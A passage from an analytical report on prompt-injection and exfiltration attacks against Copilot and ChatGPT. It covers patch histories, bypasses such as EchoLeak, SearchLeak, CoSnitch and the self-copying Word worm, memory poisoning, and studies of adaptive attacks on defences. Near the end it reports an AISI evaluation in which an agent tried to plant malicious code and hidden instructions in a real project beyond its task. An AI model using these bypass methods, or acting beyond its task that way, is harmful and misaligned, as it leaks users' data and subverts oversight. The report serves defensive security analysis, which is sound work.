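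Several Copilot flaws have become public since August 2026, but they add little to this record. CoSnitch, like Reprompt, is a Varonis attack that starts from a malicious link, and Microsoft has patched it, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Rubrik's ChatMate escaped from Copilot's code environment and didn't depend on anything Copilot displayed. Rubrik told Microsoft about it in February 2026, and Microsoft finished the fix in April, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report on Rubrik's November briefing, *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*.

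The newest disclosure is from 3 December 2026. Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("The email doesn't even need to be opened"), reports three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, collectively called ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, they could let company secrets leak without employees noticing, but this similarity doesn't establish that an earlier fix failed.

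EchoLeak and SearchLeak are the clearest bypasses because both got past the CSP and Copilot's existing attempts to neutralise outside images. The hidden-character links avoided the image restriction by using another channel, but the user had to click them.

Logue's diagram is harder to classify. If Copilot could already draw diagrams when Microsoft stopped displaying links in 2024, the fix was incomplete. If diagrams came later, their developers reintroduced a problem Microsoft had already fixed elsewhere. Rehberger's font attack had no earlier patch to bypass, although it did defeat the preview's own filter for image tags. The preview was new in autumn 2025, and nobody had reported a leak through it before.

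Aim reported its bypass six months after Copilot stopped rendering ordinary links, and SearchLeak was announced 13 months after the EchoLeak fix. These intervals are weak evidence of how long the fixes held, because they only measure the time until a researcher published or reported a bypass. The reference form of Markdown is much older than Copilot, and Bing was on the list of allowed domains before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, so both weaknesses probably existed from the day each fix shipped.

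| Finding | Type | What the earlier control checked | What it missed | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image leak in Bing Chat | Original flaw | No control on images | Any outside image address | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 |
| Links with invisible text | Bypass through another channel | Where images came from | Links that the user clicks | 17 January 2024; full attack 10 February | By 2 July 2024 |
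| EchoLeak | Bypass | Links and images in the usual Markdown form; the site an image came from | The reference form; a Teams service that fetched outside addresses | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Login button in a diagram | Bypass or new feature, depending on when diagrams arrived | Links in the text of an answer | Links inside Mermaid diagrams | 15 August 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| Fonts in the page preview | Flaw in a new feature | Image tags; the site an image came from | Style sheets and the looser list for fonts | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
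| SearchLeak | Bypass | The finished answer; the site an image came from | Markup drawn before the answer was complete; a Bing service that fetched outside addresses | No published date | June 2026 |

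## Fixes aimed at the injected instructions

Stripping links and restricting images limits what an assistant can send out, but it doesn't stop an attacker from changing a figure in a report or adding a false entry to the assistant's memory. To prevent that, a vendor has to keep planted instructions away from the model or get the model to ignore them. Vendors have tried both, and attackers have mostly responded by rewording the instructions or delivering them another way.

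### Prompts that run when a link opens

Most large assistants, including ChatGPT, accept a question inside a link to their website. If the assistant submits the question automatically, the model receives the attacker's words as the user's message, so training it to obey the user and ignore outsiders doesn't help.

OpenAI tried its unsuccessful April 2025 fix for ChatGPT on 1% of users for eight days before giving it to everyone. According to Tenable, the July version relies on a label that the browser attaches to each request, which shows whether the user came from another website. ChatGPT can therefore hold back a question that arrived through someone else's link. Rewording the question doesn't change the label, so the fix covers this whole class of attack for links on web pages. Links in desktop mail programs may be harder to catch, since the user isn't coming from another website.

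By early 2026 ordinary businesses were using such links for marketing. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports finding 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, in 60 days of AI-related links from email traffic. The prompts were meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it in later chats. The companies put them behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page, and free software exists for adding these buttons to a website. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. It advises security teams to search for links whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "authoritative", but companies can evade this search by choosing other words.

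Microsoft's consumer Copilot also ran prompts from links. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real site and Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session. The attack continued even if the victim closed the tab.

Copilot had two safeguards against leaking data this way. It usually wouldn't open a web address without a plausible reason, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before opening it. Researchers at Varonis got past the first safeguard by giving Copilot a pretext. The data removal applied only to the initial request, so they had Copilot do everything twice. In their test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent it on the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

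The attacker's server could also reply to each request with new instructions, which let the attacker request more data based on what the server had already received. Anyone inspecting the original link would have seen only the first step. A check that covers only the start of a conversation is poorly suited to stopping such an attack, and Varonis recommends that safeguards continue to apply to repeated actions and follow-up requests.

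Varonis announced in January 2026 that Microsoft had patched Reprompt, which had not affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis had already reported another one-click attack on the consumer Copilot in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches for it about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. Varonis doesn't give the CVE number, but it appears in PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)*.

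The researchers found CoSnitch partly by asking Copilot about itself. Copilot's output included the claim that links couldn't run prompts automatically. When the researchers pressed for reasons, the output listed settings that Microsoft had disabled and described an undocumented one. Models often describe their own software incorrectly, but the undocumented setting worked when the researchers tried it.

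Without that setting, a link only filled in Copilot's text box and waited for the user to press Enter. In Varonis's account of Reprompt, an ordinary link had been enough to run the prompt, so Microsoft seems to have stopped automatic submission but left another way to switch it on. The prompt could make Copilot read the user's connected accounts, including Gmail, encode what it found and open an address containing the result to "summarise" the page. In one test Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

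CoSnitch is best classed as a recurrence, because there's no direct evidence that it bypassed the Reprompt patch. Varonis reported CoSnitch before announcing that patch and doesn't say whether it retested the attack afterwards. But Microsoft still needed to patch CoSnitch seven months after the announcement, which suggests that its work on Reprompt didn't fix the wider problem. Microsoft had known about CoSnitch for about two months when it warned the public in February 2026 about links that run prompts.

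### Self-copying instructions in Copilot for Word

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found an attack on Copilot for Word that doesn't need to send any data out. His blog post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) describes how instructions hidden in a document can take effect when Copilot uses it as source material for a new one. Copilot alters the new document as instructed and copies the hidden instructions into it. If someone later uses that document as a source, the same thing can happen again, even if the attacker's original file is gone. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the figures in a financial report.

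His timeline shows Microsoft trying two fixes:

- **6 March 2026:** Måløy reports the attack. Microsoft confirms it on 31 March.
- **3 April:** Microsoft releases its first mitigation, a new version of Copilot's editing feature.
- **9 April:** Måløy confirms that his original wording no longer works. The same day, he gets the attack through with a different task, and Microsoft opens a second case the next day.
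- **14 July:** Microsoft releases its second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5.
- **15 July:** Måløy reproduces the attack, including the self-copying, on GPT-5.6, the newest model available.
- **28 July:** He publishes after 144 days, having twice extended the usual 90-day deadline.

Måløy bypassed the April fix six days after it shipped and the July fix one day after. Those intervals reflect how soon Måløy tried again, and the rewritten attacks might have worked as soon as each fix shipped.

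The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* describes the April fix as blocking Måløy's exact wording. Microsoft had changed the whole editing feature, so that wording may have failed for some other reason. Either way, an attacker could still get hidden instructions obeyed by asking for something else. The July result is slightly harder to interpret because the fix was GPT-5.5 and Måløy tested GPT-5.6. It shows that an even newer model still followed the instructions, but not how the two models compare. One success also doesn't show how often the attack works.

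At publication, Måløy wrote that he had reproduced the attack with all of Microsoft's mitigations in place and that the attempts "did not close the class". He withheld the attack's wording. Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* (2026), a Polish news report, says that he had offered Microsoft two more weeks after the July failure, that a fix was in preparation and that the flaw was still open. Neither Måløy nor Microsoft is known to have announced a fix since.

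The attack spreads more slowly than a conventional computer worm, because it copies itself only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected file is among Copilot's sources. The user doesn't always have to choose that file. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Copilot can find it while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material.

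Måløy thinks filtering can't solve the problem. According to iTnews, he argues that a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document has already influenced the model. Putting a detector in front of the model would give the detector the same problem, since it would need to be about as capable as the model it protects.

The first half of the argument is weaker than the second. A separate detector that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" can't alter a report, so fooling it does less damage than fooling Copilot. But it still has to recognise a well-disguised instruction, and if it fails, Copilot reads the document anyway. Microsoft could also use ordinary code to stop Copilot from adding text that readers can't see, which would expose the copied instructions. The altered figures would remain, because they look like any others.

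Måløy advises customers to review source documents before giving them to Copilot and to check the results before sharing them. Checking the results is more useful, since a reader can compare numbers with the source but may not see hidden text. He also proposes that generated documents record which sources the model used and what it changed, which would help people trace an infection but wouldn't prevent one.

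He found a related flaw in Outlook, CVE-2026-55145, in which hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot change the times in a daily calendar summary or put internal material into replies to the attacker. Microsoft's fix works only if the customer enables a setting that flags external senders. That suggests the fix depends at least partly on where an email came from, which is a better basis than its wording.

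### Injected writes to Copilot's memory

Microsoft enabled memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot by default. Rehberger showed that a malicious document could add false memories or delete real ones. His attack, described on Embrace The Red, plants an instruction that waits for the user's next reply. Copilot summarises the document and ends with a harmless question. When the user answers, Copilot saves the attacker's text to memory. The only sign is a small notice that Copilot has updated its memory.

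A vendor may allow Copilot to save a memory only after the user has said something, on the assumption that the user's message shows what they want. The delay gets around this reasonable safeguard because the user is replying to a question the attacker chose.

Microsoft didn't explain its memory fixes of 6 December 2025, which it reported for both versions of Copilot. Rehberger takes "fixed" to mean that "more model robustness training and content blocking occurs on the way in", and he reached a similar conclusion about the navigation attack. If he's right, a document that gets past these defenses could still lead Copilot to write to memory.

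Two later disclosures fit that reading. CoSnitch also included a web page that wrote to the consumer Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary. Varonis says only that it reported the flaw in December, which could have been before or after the 6 December fix. But Microsoft patched the flaw in August, so the earlier fix probably didn't cover it. In June 2026, Måløy disclosed that a page could plant a memory through Copilot's summarise button, and that the memory then carried over between the user's web and work sessions. iTnews reports that Microsoft fixed this for all business customers without their having to do anything.

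Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), published on 22 June, credits Rehberger as the first finder and also thanks Måløy and Gal Zror. It describes the current controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them before Copilot saves anything. A second check, called Task Adherence, compares each explicit memory write with what the user seems to have wanted. Copilot also logs memory changes so that a company's security staff can investigate them. These logs are probably new, because they did not exist according to Microsoft documentation that Rehberger quoted in April.

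Task Adherence is a better idea than the classifier, because a planted memory can look ordinary. "Remember this site as a trusted source" is a reasonable request from a user but an attack when it comes from the site. Microsoft recognises this in its design principles, which call for establishing the user's intent and recording a memory's source before saving it. They also call for enforcing memory access outside the model, since "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary."

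Microsoft doesn't explain how Task Adherence infers intent. If another model makes that judgment, an attacker can try to fool it too. A simpler fix, which Rehberger had already advised for ChatGPT, is to ask the user before saving a memory, unless the user's original message clearly requests it. Ordinary code could enforce this step even if the model had been fooled, but a busy user might approve a malicious entry that looks harmless.

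### Why defences fail against attackers who adapt

Vendors and researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. The results can look excellent, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules.

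Their attackers repeatedly proposed an attack, observed how the defended model responded, and modified the most promising version. One attacker was a language model trained on its own successes, another evolved a population of attacks, and a third used the model's internal calculations. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported success rates for attackers close to zero. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

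| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from the rest | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag injections | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag injections | 71% |
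| MELON | Runs the task again with a dummy request and looks for matching actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%.

Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step needed to complete the user's task, which helps explain the drop. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against these attacks, because the harmful action appears to be part of carrying it out. Detectors struggled for a similar reason. A note about a company policy that requires deleting a temporary file isn't obviously hostile, and a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag a lot of legitimate office email.

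Training a model on known attacks teaches it what those attacks look like. Nasr and colleagues point out that attack datasets are small and that attackers deliberately look for inputs outside them. In most machine learning, a model that overfits its training examples still does fairly well on similar cases, but in security the attacker picks the cases. Research on image classifiers found the same problem years earlier. The training that helped there used new attacks generated against the model as it learned, and even then the model became robust mainly to the kinds of attack used in training.

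The study deliberately favoured attackers. It assumed they had plenty of computing power, gave some of them the detector's confidence scores, and aimed to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. The numbers also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Still, the human contestants succeeded in every case with only limited feedback. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the contestants collectively. Måløy, a single blogger, got past each of Microsoft's two fixes for Word within days, so attackers evidently don't always need the resources the study assumed.

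Newer work mostly supports this. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises an earlier evaluation by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attackers beat each of eight defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Those that did best on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, still let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The paper attributes this partly to defences that judge the outside text by itself instead of checking whether the resulting action serves the user's task. It also found that adversarial training covered too few of the strategies an attacker might use.

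In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, adjusting its approach as it went. Across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret, although Claude took longer. The only successful configuration used ordinary code to check the model's answer before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

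That result supports relying on code rather than on instructions to the model, but the task suited the filter. The researchers had planted the secrets, and code can search for a secret known in advance. An email assistant may have to protect anything in the inbox, and ShadowLeak showed that simple encoding can get data past a check for personal information.

One defence, *AttriGuard* (2026), has done noticeably better. It tries to determine whether outside text, and not the user's request, caused an agent's action. When its developers tested it against adaptive attacks on a subset of AgentDojo, 6.56% of attempts succeeded with a Gemini model and 9.84% with Llama, and giving the attacker more tries didn't raise those rates. The percentages match four and six successes out of 61. If that was the sample, the true rates could be as high as about 16% and 20%, which would still be far better than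 the results in the table. But nobody independent of the project appears to have taken part in the test, and a new attacker might find an approach the developers didn't.

Failing to find an attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, tried an automated adaptive attacker, but the attacker never succeeded against most configurations and so had no successes to learn from. The paper concludes that this is weak evidence for the defence, since a better attacker might have made progress, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

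### What an average success rate means when attackers can retry

Current models resist most individual attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Contestants had to make an agent perform a harmful action and hide it from the user. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Some attempts may have caused harm but not counted as successes because the agent didn't hide the action.

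A rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but it describes one attempt. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3.2% | 28% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

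An attacker would need about eight attempts for a 50% chance of success against the weakest model in the contest and about 139 against the strongest. That difference is a real improvement, particularly if the vendor notices repeated failures and blocks the account. But an attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for it can email 1,000 people once each and expect about five successes, even if they all use the strongest model.

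Real attempts aren't independent, however. An email that failed once may fail again when resent, in which case the table overstates the risk. The average can also hide a few very effective attacks among many poor ones, and an attacker who finds an effective one will reuse it.

An earlier contest suggests how large that second effect can be. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers about 1.8 million attempts by nearly 2,000 people against 22 models, of which roughly 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The researchers then tested a smaller set of the contest's attacks on a range of forbidden behaviours. With one attempt per behaviour, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. At a steady 3.4% per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded only about 29% of the time. The attacks also worked on models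 that hadn't been in the contest, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those models are older, and the Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test resisted every attempt. But attackers can open their own account with the same assistant and send it planted emails, learning from its refusals until an email works. The victim might then receive only the successful version, with no earlier failures for anyone to notice.

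## Did the fixes lower exposure or move it?

When a vendor closes one route, its users may be safer, or attackers may reach the same data another way. It is easier to tell which has happened after splitting exposure into parts:

- what the attacker has to arrange beforehand
- what the user has to do
- which data the assistant can reach
- how much data one request can carry
- how long the route stays open after someone reports it

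The parts of exposure have no common unit, so they can't be added into a single score. If a fix improves one part and leaves the others unchanged, exposure has fallen. Often one part improves while another gets worse, because vendors keep adding features while they patch.

Figures for how long an attack route stayed open are minimums. Outsiders seldom know when an attacker could first have used the route, so they count from the date it was reported.

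A step that the user has to take protects people only if some of them refuse to take it. Willison discusses a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through each session, the company running the test replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic, which was arguing for its auto mode, said the mode would have blocked 89% of those actions. Developers who approve commands all day may be less careful than someone who sees one odd link in a chat, so the refusal rate doesn't carry over directly, but it is still a reason to doubt that a required click is much of a barrier.

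### ChatGPT's links and Copilot's rendering compared

| Attack and date of report | Attacker arranges | User does | Data within reach | One request carries | Open after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT image leak, April 2023 | Planted text and a web server | Brings the text into a chat | The conversation | A passage of text | About 8 months |
| ChatGPT trusted storage, October 2024 | An account with a storage service | Has ChatGPT read a file or page | The conversation; later also recent chats and Drive files | A passage | About 10 months |
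| ChatGPT Bing links, December 2024 | One indexed page per letter | Has ChatGPT read a page | The conversation and memories | One character | No confirmed fix |
| ShadowLeak, June 2025 | One email | Asks Deep Research to go through the mail | Connected accounts | A passage | About 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent, September 2025 | An email listing 37 or more addresses | Asks for any Gmail task | Connected accounts, memories and past chats | One character | 81 days |
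| Bing Chat image leak, April 2023 | A comment or advertisement on a page | Chats with the page open | The page and the chat | A passage | Up to 68 days |
| Copilot links with hidden text, February 2024 | An email or shared document | Uses Copilot, then clicks a link | The mailbox | A passage | Up to 143 days |
| EchoLeak, January 2025 | An email and a Teams service that fetches outside addresses | Asks a work question | Mail and company files | A passage | About 4 months |
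| Copilot diagram, August 2025 | A spreadsheet | Asks for a summary, then clicks a fake button | Recent emails | Several emails | 42 days |
| Copilot fonts, October 2025 | A shared document | Types anything to Copilot | Whatever Copilot can reach | A passage | 140 days |
| SearchLeak, announced June 2026 | A link and a Bing service that fetches outside addresses | Clicks the link | Mail, meetings and files | A subject line in the demonstration | Unknown |

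The biggest difference between the two products is how much data a request can carry. In all six Microsoft attacks, including the Bing Chat attack in 2023 and SearchLeak in 2026, the model itself wrote the stolen data into an address, which leaves room for a whole passage. Microsoft closed each route, but the next one could carry about as much data.

OpenAI's exact-link rule limited the leak to one character per request. Progress before that rule was uneven. Tenable's Bing links also leaked one character at a time, but the storage attack got whole passages past the same check, and ShadowLeak then made leaks of that size possible again through a new feature.

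Attackers could reach more data in both products over time. In 2023 they could take the conversation from ChatGPT, or the open page and chat from Bing Chat. By 2025 they could reach mailboxes and company files. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes ChatGPT's connections to outside accounts as useful to both users and attackers.

Radware points out that an attacker can both plant instructions in a connected service and steal data from it. It names eight such services: Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, OneDrive, Slack, Microsoft Teams, Jira and GitHub. If text planted in any of them can lead to a leak from any of them, there are 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. Few people connect all eight, and the combinations aren't equally likely. But a ninth service would add 17 more, so the number of combinations grows faster than the number of services. A check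 on outgoing requests can cover all of them at once, which is a good argument for putting the control there.

Whether OpenAI's fixes lowered exposure therefore depends on the comparison. ZombieAgent's victims were better off with the exact-link rule than they would have been without it, because the attacker needed about forty requests to steal a name and address that ShadowLeak had sent in one. But the same people had much more to lose than ChatGPT users did in 2023. Under the rule, stealing a six-digit login code takes six requests instead of one, while stealing a ten-page contract of 30,000 characters would take about 30,000. The rule protects the contract far better than the code, which ChatGPT couldn't read until users could connect their mail.

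Microsoft's fixes are harder to credit with a lasting reduction in exposure. Three of the six attacks required the user to click something, but this requirement did not become more common. The font attack of late 2025, for example, needed only ordinary use. Over time, attackers did need longer chains of weaknesses. Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bing Chat met no control on images, whereas Aim Labs had to get past several controls to build EchoLeak.

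### How soon someone got past each fix

OpenAI told Radware on 3 September 2025 that it had fixed ShadowLeak. Radware reported ZombieAgent 23 days later, and OpenAI took another 81 days to fix that. OpenAI had probably shipped the first fix in early August, so it held for longer than 23 days.

Eight bypasses have dates that are at least approximately known for both the fix and what came after it:

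| Fix | What got past it | Interval | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| url_safe on the web, December 2023 | Single-character addresses on the attacker's own server | Hours | Rehberger, who had reported the image leak |
| Second Word mitigation, July 2026 | Reworded instructions | 1 day | Måløy, who had reported the first attack |
| First Word mitigation, April 2026 | Instructions for a different task | 6 days | Måløy |
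| url_safe in the macOS app, September 2024 | Trusted storage | A few weeks | Rehberger, who had reported the macOS leak |
| Exact-link rule, August 2025 | ZombieAgent | About 7 weeks, or 23 days from the notice | Radware, which had reported ShadowLeak |
| Copilot stops showing ordinary links, by July 2024 | EchoLeak | About 6 months | Aim Labs, new to the sequence |
| url_safe on the web, December 2023 | Bing links | About 12 months | Tenable, new to the sequence |
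| EchoLeak fix, May 2025 | SearchLeak | 13 months to the announcement | Varonis, new to the sequence |

Whoever had reported the original flaw found every bypass that came within weeks, and someone else found every bypass that took months. A researcher who has just reported a flaw already has a working test, knows the product and wants to see whether the fix works. Someone new has to start by choosing the product. The long intervals are probably weak evidence of how strong Microsoft's fixes were, because Aim Labs and Varonis weren't waiting to test those fixes when they shipped.

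These eight cases are a small sample, skewed toward fixes that were bypassed, because a researcher who tests a fix and fails to break it usually has nothing to publish. Rehberger did mention twice, for Bing Chat and for the links with hidden text, that his attack stopped working after Microsoft's fix, but he may not have tried very hard to find a variant either time.

OpenAI seems to be fixing reported flaws a little faster. It took about eight months to fix the first image leak and ten to fix the storage bypass, then about seven weeks for ShadowLeak and 81 days for ZombieAgent. Microsoft's times show no such trend. Its quickest fix, for the diagram flaw in September 2025, took 42 days, but the next reported flaw, in the preview that loaded fonts, took 140.

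### Whether the attacks have become costlier

Radware's claim that ZombieAgent made OpenAI's rule on links ineffective is fair for short secrets but not for a long document. By Radware's own figures, the attack had to prepare 370 addresses to send ten characters in order.

In *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, an article in a workplace technology trade publication, McCann (2026) argues that each guardrail treats a symptom of a problem in the model. The SearchLeak patch closed the path that Varonis had documented but did not fix that underlying problem. Måløy reached a similar conclusion about Word after two mitigations.

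Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the cause of prompt injection gives this position some support. Software marks each piece of text as coming from the system, the user or the model itself, but the researchers found that models rely more on the text's style than on these marks to decide whose words they are reading. Rewriting hostile text to look less like the model's own reasoning cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have found the two versions equivalent. According to Willison, the researchers expect defences against injection to remain a game of whack-a-mole until models can perceive these roles properly.

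Willison thinks the laboratories' training of their models appears to have made injection much harder. He objects to relying on that training, though, and still advises against any system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

OpenAI and Microsoft mostly don't dispute that the cause remains. OpenAI calls leaks through addresses "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix". Microsoft says its protections include filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, controls over memory, and monitoring. It also says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour researchers reported.

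That last claim is weak evidence, since Måløy's original wording also stopped working after a mitigation, and a new version then got past that mitigation. Blocking one phrase and removing the flaw both make the original report impossible to reproduce, so someone has to try a variant to tell which kind of fix was made.

Rehberger, who has broken more of these fixes than most people, writes on Embrace The Red that the public-index check is "a significant improvement" that makes attacks more complex but doesn't solve the problem. In his Copilot talk, he recommended that Microsoft adopt something similar because it limits leaks on a large scale.

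The two sides are closer on the facts than their language suggests. The critics' examples show that data still leaks, and OpenAI concedes that some will. They disagree about how much it matters that an attack now takes more effort, which depends on who has to make that effort and how often.

SearchLeak was hard to discover because Varonis had to combine three separate weaknesses, one of which depended on timing. But anyone who knew the chain could have attacked another victim with just a link, and McCann notes that writing the link took no great skill. Controls that only make discovery harder protect users until somebody finds an attack, and then offer very little protection until the vendor patches again.

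The exact-link rule made every attack take more work. A ZombieAgent attacker needs a request for each character stolen, and each request is another chance for the agent to make a mistake or for OpenAI to notice. Publishing the method doesn't remove that requirement. The index check means the attacker also needs a set of indexed pages, but the same set works against any number of victims, so only the number of requests grows with each theft.

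By that test, OpenAI's later fixes lowered exposure even after disclosure, at least for large amounts of data. Most of Microsoft's fixes for Copilot's rendering made working attacks harder to find. Removing clickable links from diagrams is a partial exception, because it removed a feature that every attack of that kind would have needed.

### What the published disclosures leave out

This evidence covers only flaws that researchers looked for and published. ChatGPT and Copilot have the longest records partly because so many people study them. An assistant with no published bypasses may be safer, or nobody may have had the time to test it.

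Vendors also decide what enters the public record. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* gives a catalogue number to a flaw that Microsoft had already fully mitigated and that requires no action from customers. Its stated purpose is transparency. This is good practice, but it means that Microsoft's count can rise without its products getting any worse. MITRE refused to give a number to the flaw in ChatGPT's browsing tool because customers don't control the software. Counting catalogue entries would therefore make ChatGPT look safer than Copilot for reasons unrelated to security.

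The biggest gap in the public record is failed attacks. Nearly all the recorded attacks succeeded, so nobody can say what share a fix stops. The counts that include failures come from contests and commissioned tests. Fernando Irarrázaval challenged the public to make his OpenClaw agent reveal a secret by sending the agent email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and according to Willison, nobody got the secret. The attempts cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use and got his Google account suspended for receiving too much mail. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against acting on the contents of any email.

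The 6,000 failed attempts were not independent, because contestants tend to try similar things, and they were not typical of real attacks. Willison observes that they don't rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts had been independent and typical, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

A count of failed attacks can soon become misleading, as it did in August 2026. Early that month, Anthropic reported 720 failed attempts by Trajectory Labs against Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wrote about that result on 8 August, and on 27 August he reported an attack on the same mode by Rehberger. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time against Claude Opus 5, one of the models Trajectory Labs tested. In a few runs, auto mode let the harmful program start and then blocked Claude's attempt to shut it down.

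Both results can be right, because the 720 failures measured resistance to one kind of attack and Rehberger used another. In his attack, the model runs ordinary code in an environment the attacker has tampered with, without ever following a planted instruction. Willison accepted a reader's point that this isn't classic prompt injection. The distinction makes no practical difference to the user, whose machine still runs the attacker's code.

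New features complicate the count further. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, launched in January 2026 with an allowlist of domains it could contact. By 14 January, Willison was writing about a bypass that PromptArmor had found. The list included Anthropic's own developer service, so an attacker with an account there could have the agent upload the victim's files to that account. The storage bypass of 2024 had exploited the same weakness in ChatGPT. The Cowork case shouldn't count as a bypassed patch, because no fix to ChatGPT failed, but someone who switched from ChatGPT to Cowork would still have been exposed to that weakness.

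### Known attacks outside the laboratory

Vendors have reported almost no exploitation of the flaws in the two sequences. Real attacks may be rare, or they may leave victims no trace. The vendors hold the logs that could show which explanation is right.

In one case where a vendor searched for injected prompts and published its count, Microsoft found links designed to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. Microsoft stresses that real companies, not hackers or scammers, were behind every one. Several promoted sites with health or financial advice, and one came from a security vendor. The most aggressive put a full sales pitch into the assistant's memory. Microsoft counted only promotional prompts, so its figure doesn't measure theft, but it does show that people outside research routinely use injected instructions when they can make money at little risk.

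Willison also describes a damaging attack on Cline, a coding agent. Cline's developers used Claude to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could eventually give an attacker the keys that Cline used to publish new versions. The developers were slow to act on his warning, and an anonymous attacker released an altered version of Cline. It installed OpenClaw on users' computers but did nothing worse. The delay between Khan's report and the fix left users exposed, and a faster response would probably have prevented the attack.

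Other criminals haven't used hidden text. In 2026, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to attach a new email address to them. Willison thinks this barely qualifies as prompt injection. Simple requests like this may help explain why the elaborate attacks on Copilot have no known victims, since an attacker with an easier way in doesn't need to chain weaknesses together.

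AI agents have also tried injection on real targets without being asked. In a July 2026 cyber evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access with their developers' safety filters switched off. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook a public software project for part of its task and tried to get malicious code into it. Among other methods, it hid instructions in a bug report to influence other coding agents. The institute says the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm.

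These incidents show that people and agents use the technique in earnest, but none involved a bypass of a patched assistant, so they don't establish whether the fixes to ChatGPT and Copilot have stopped anyone. In an essay that Willison recommends, Rehberger warns against reading too much into the small number of reported attacks. He uses "the normalisation of deviance", a term from the study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, for organisations that get away with an unsafe practice and come to regard it as safe.

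### Variants of patched flaws in ordinary software

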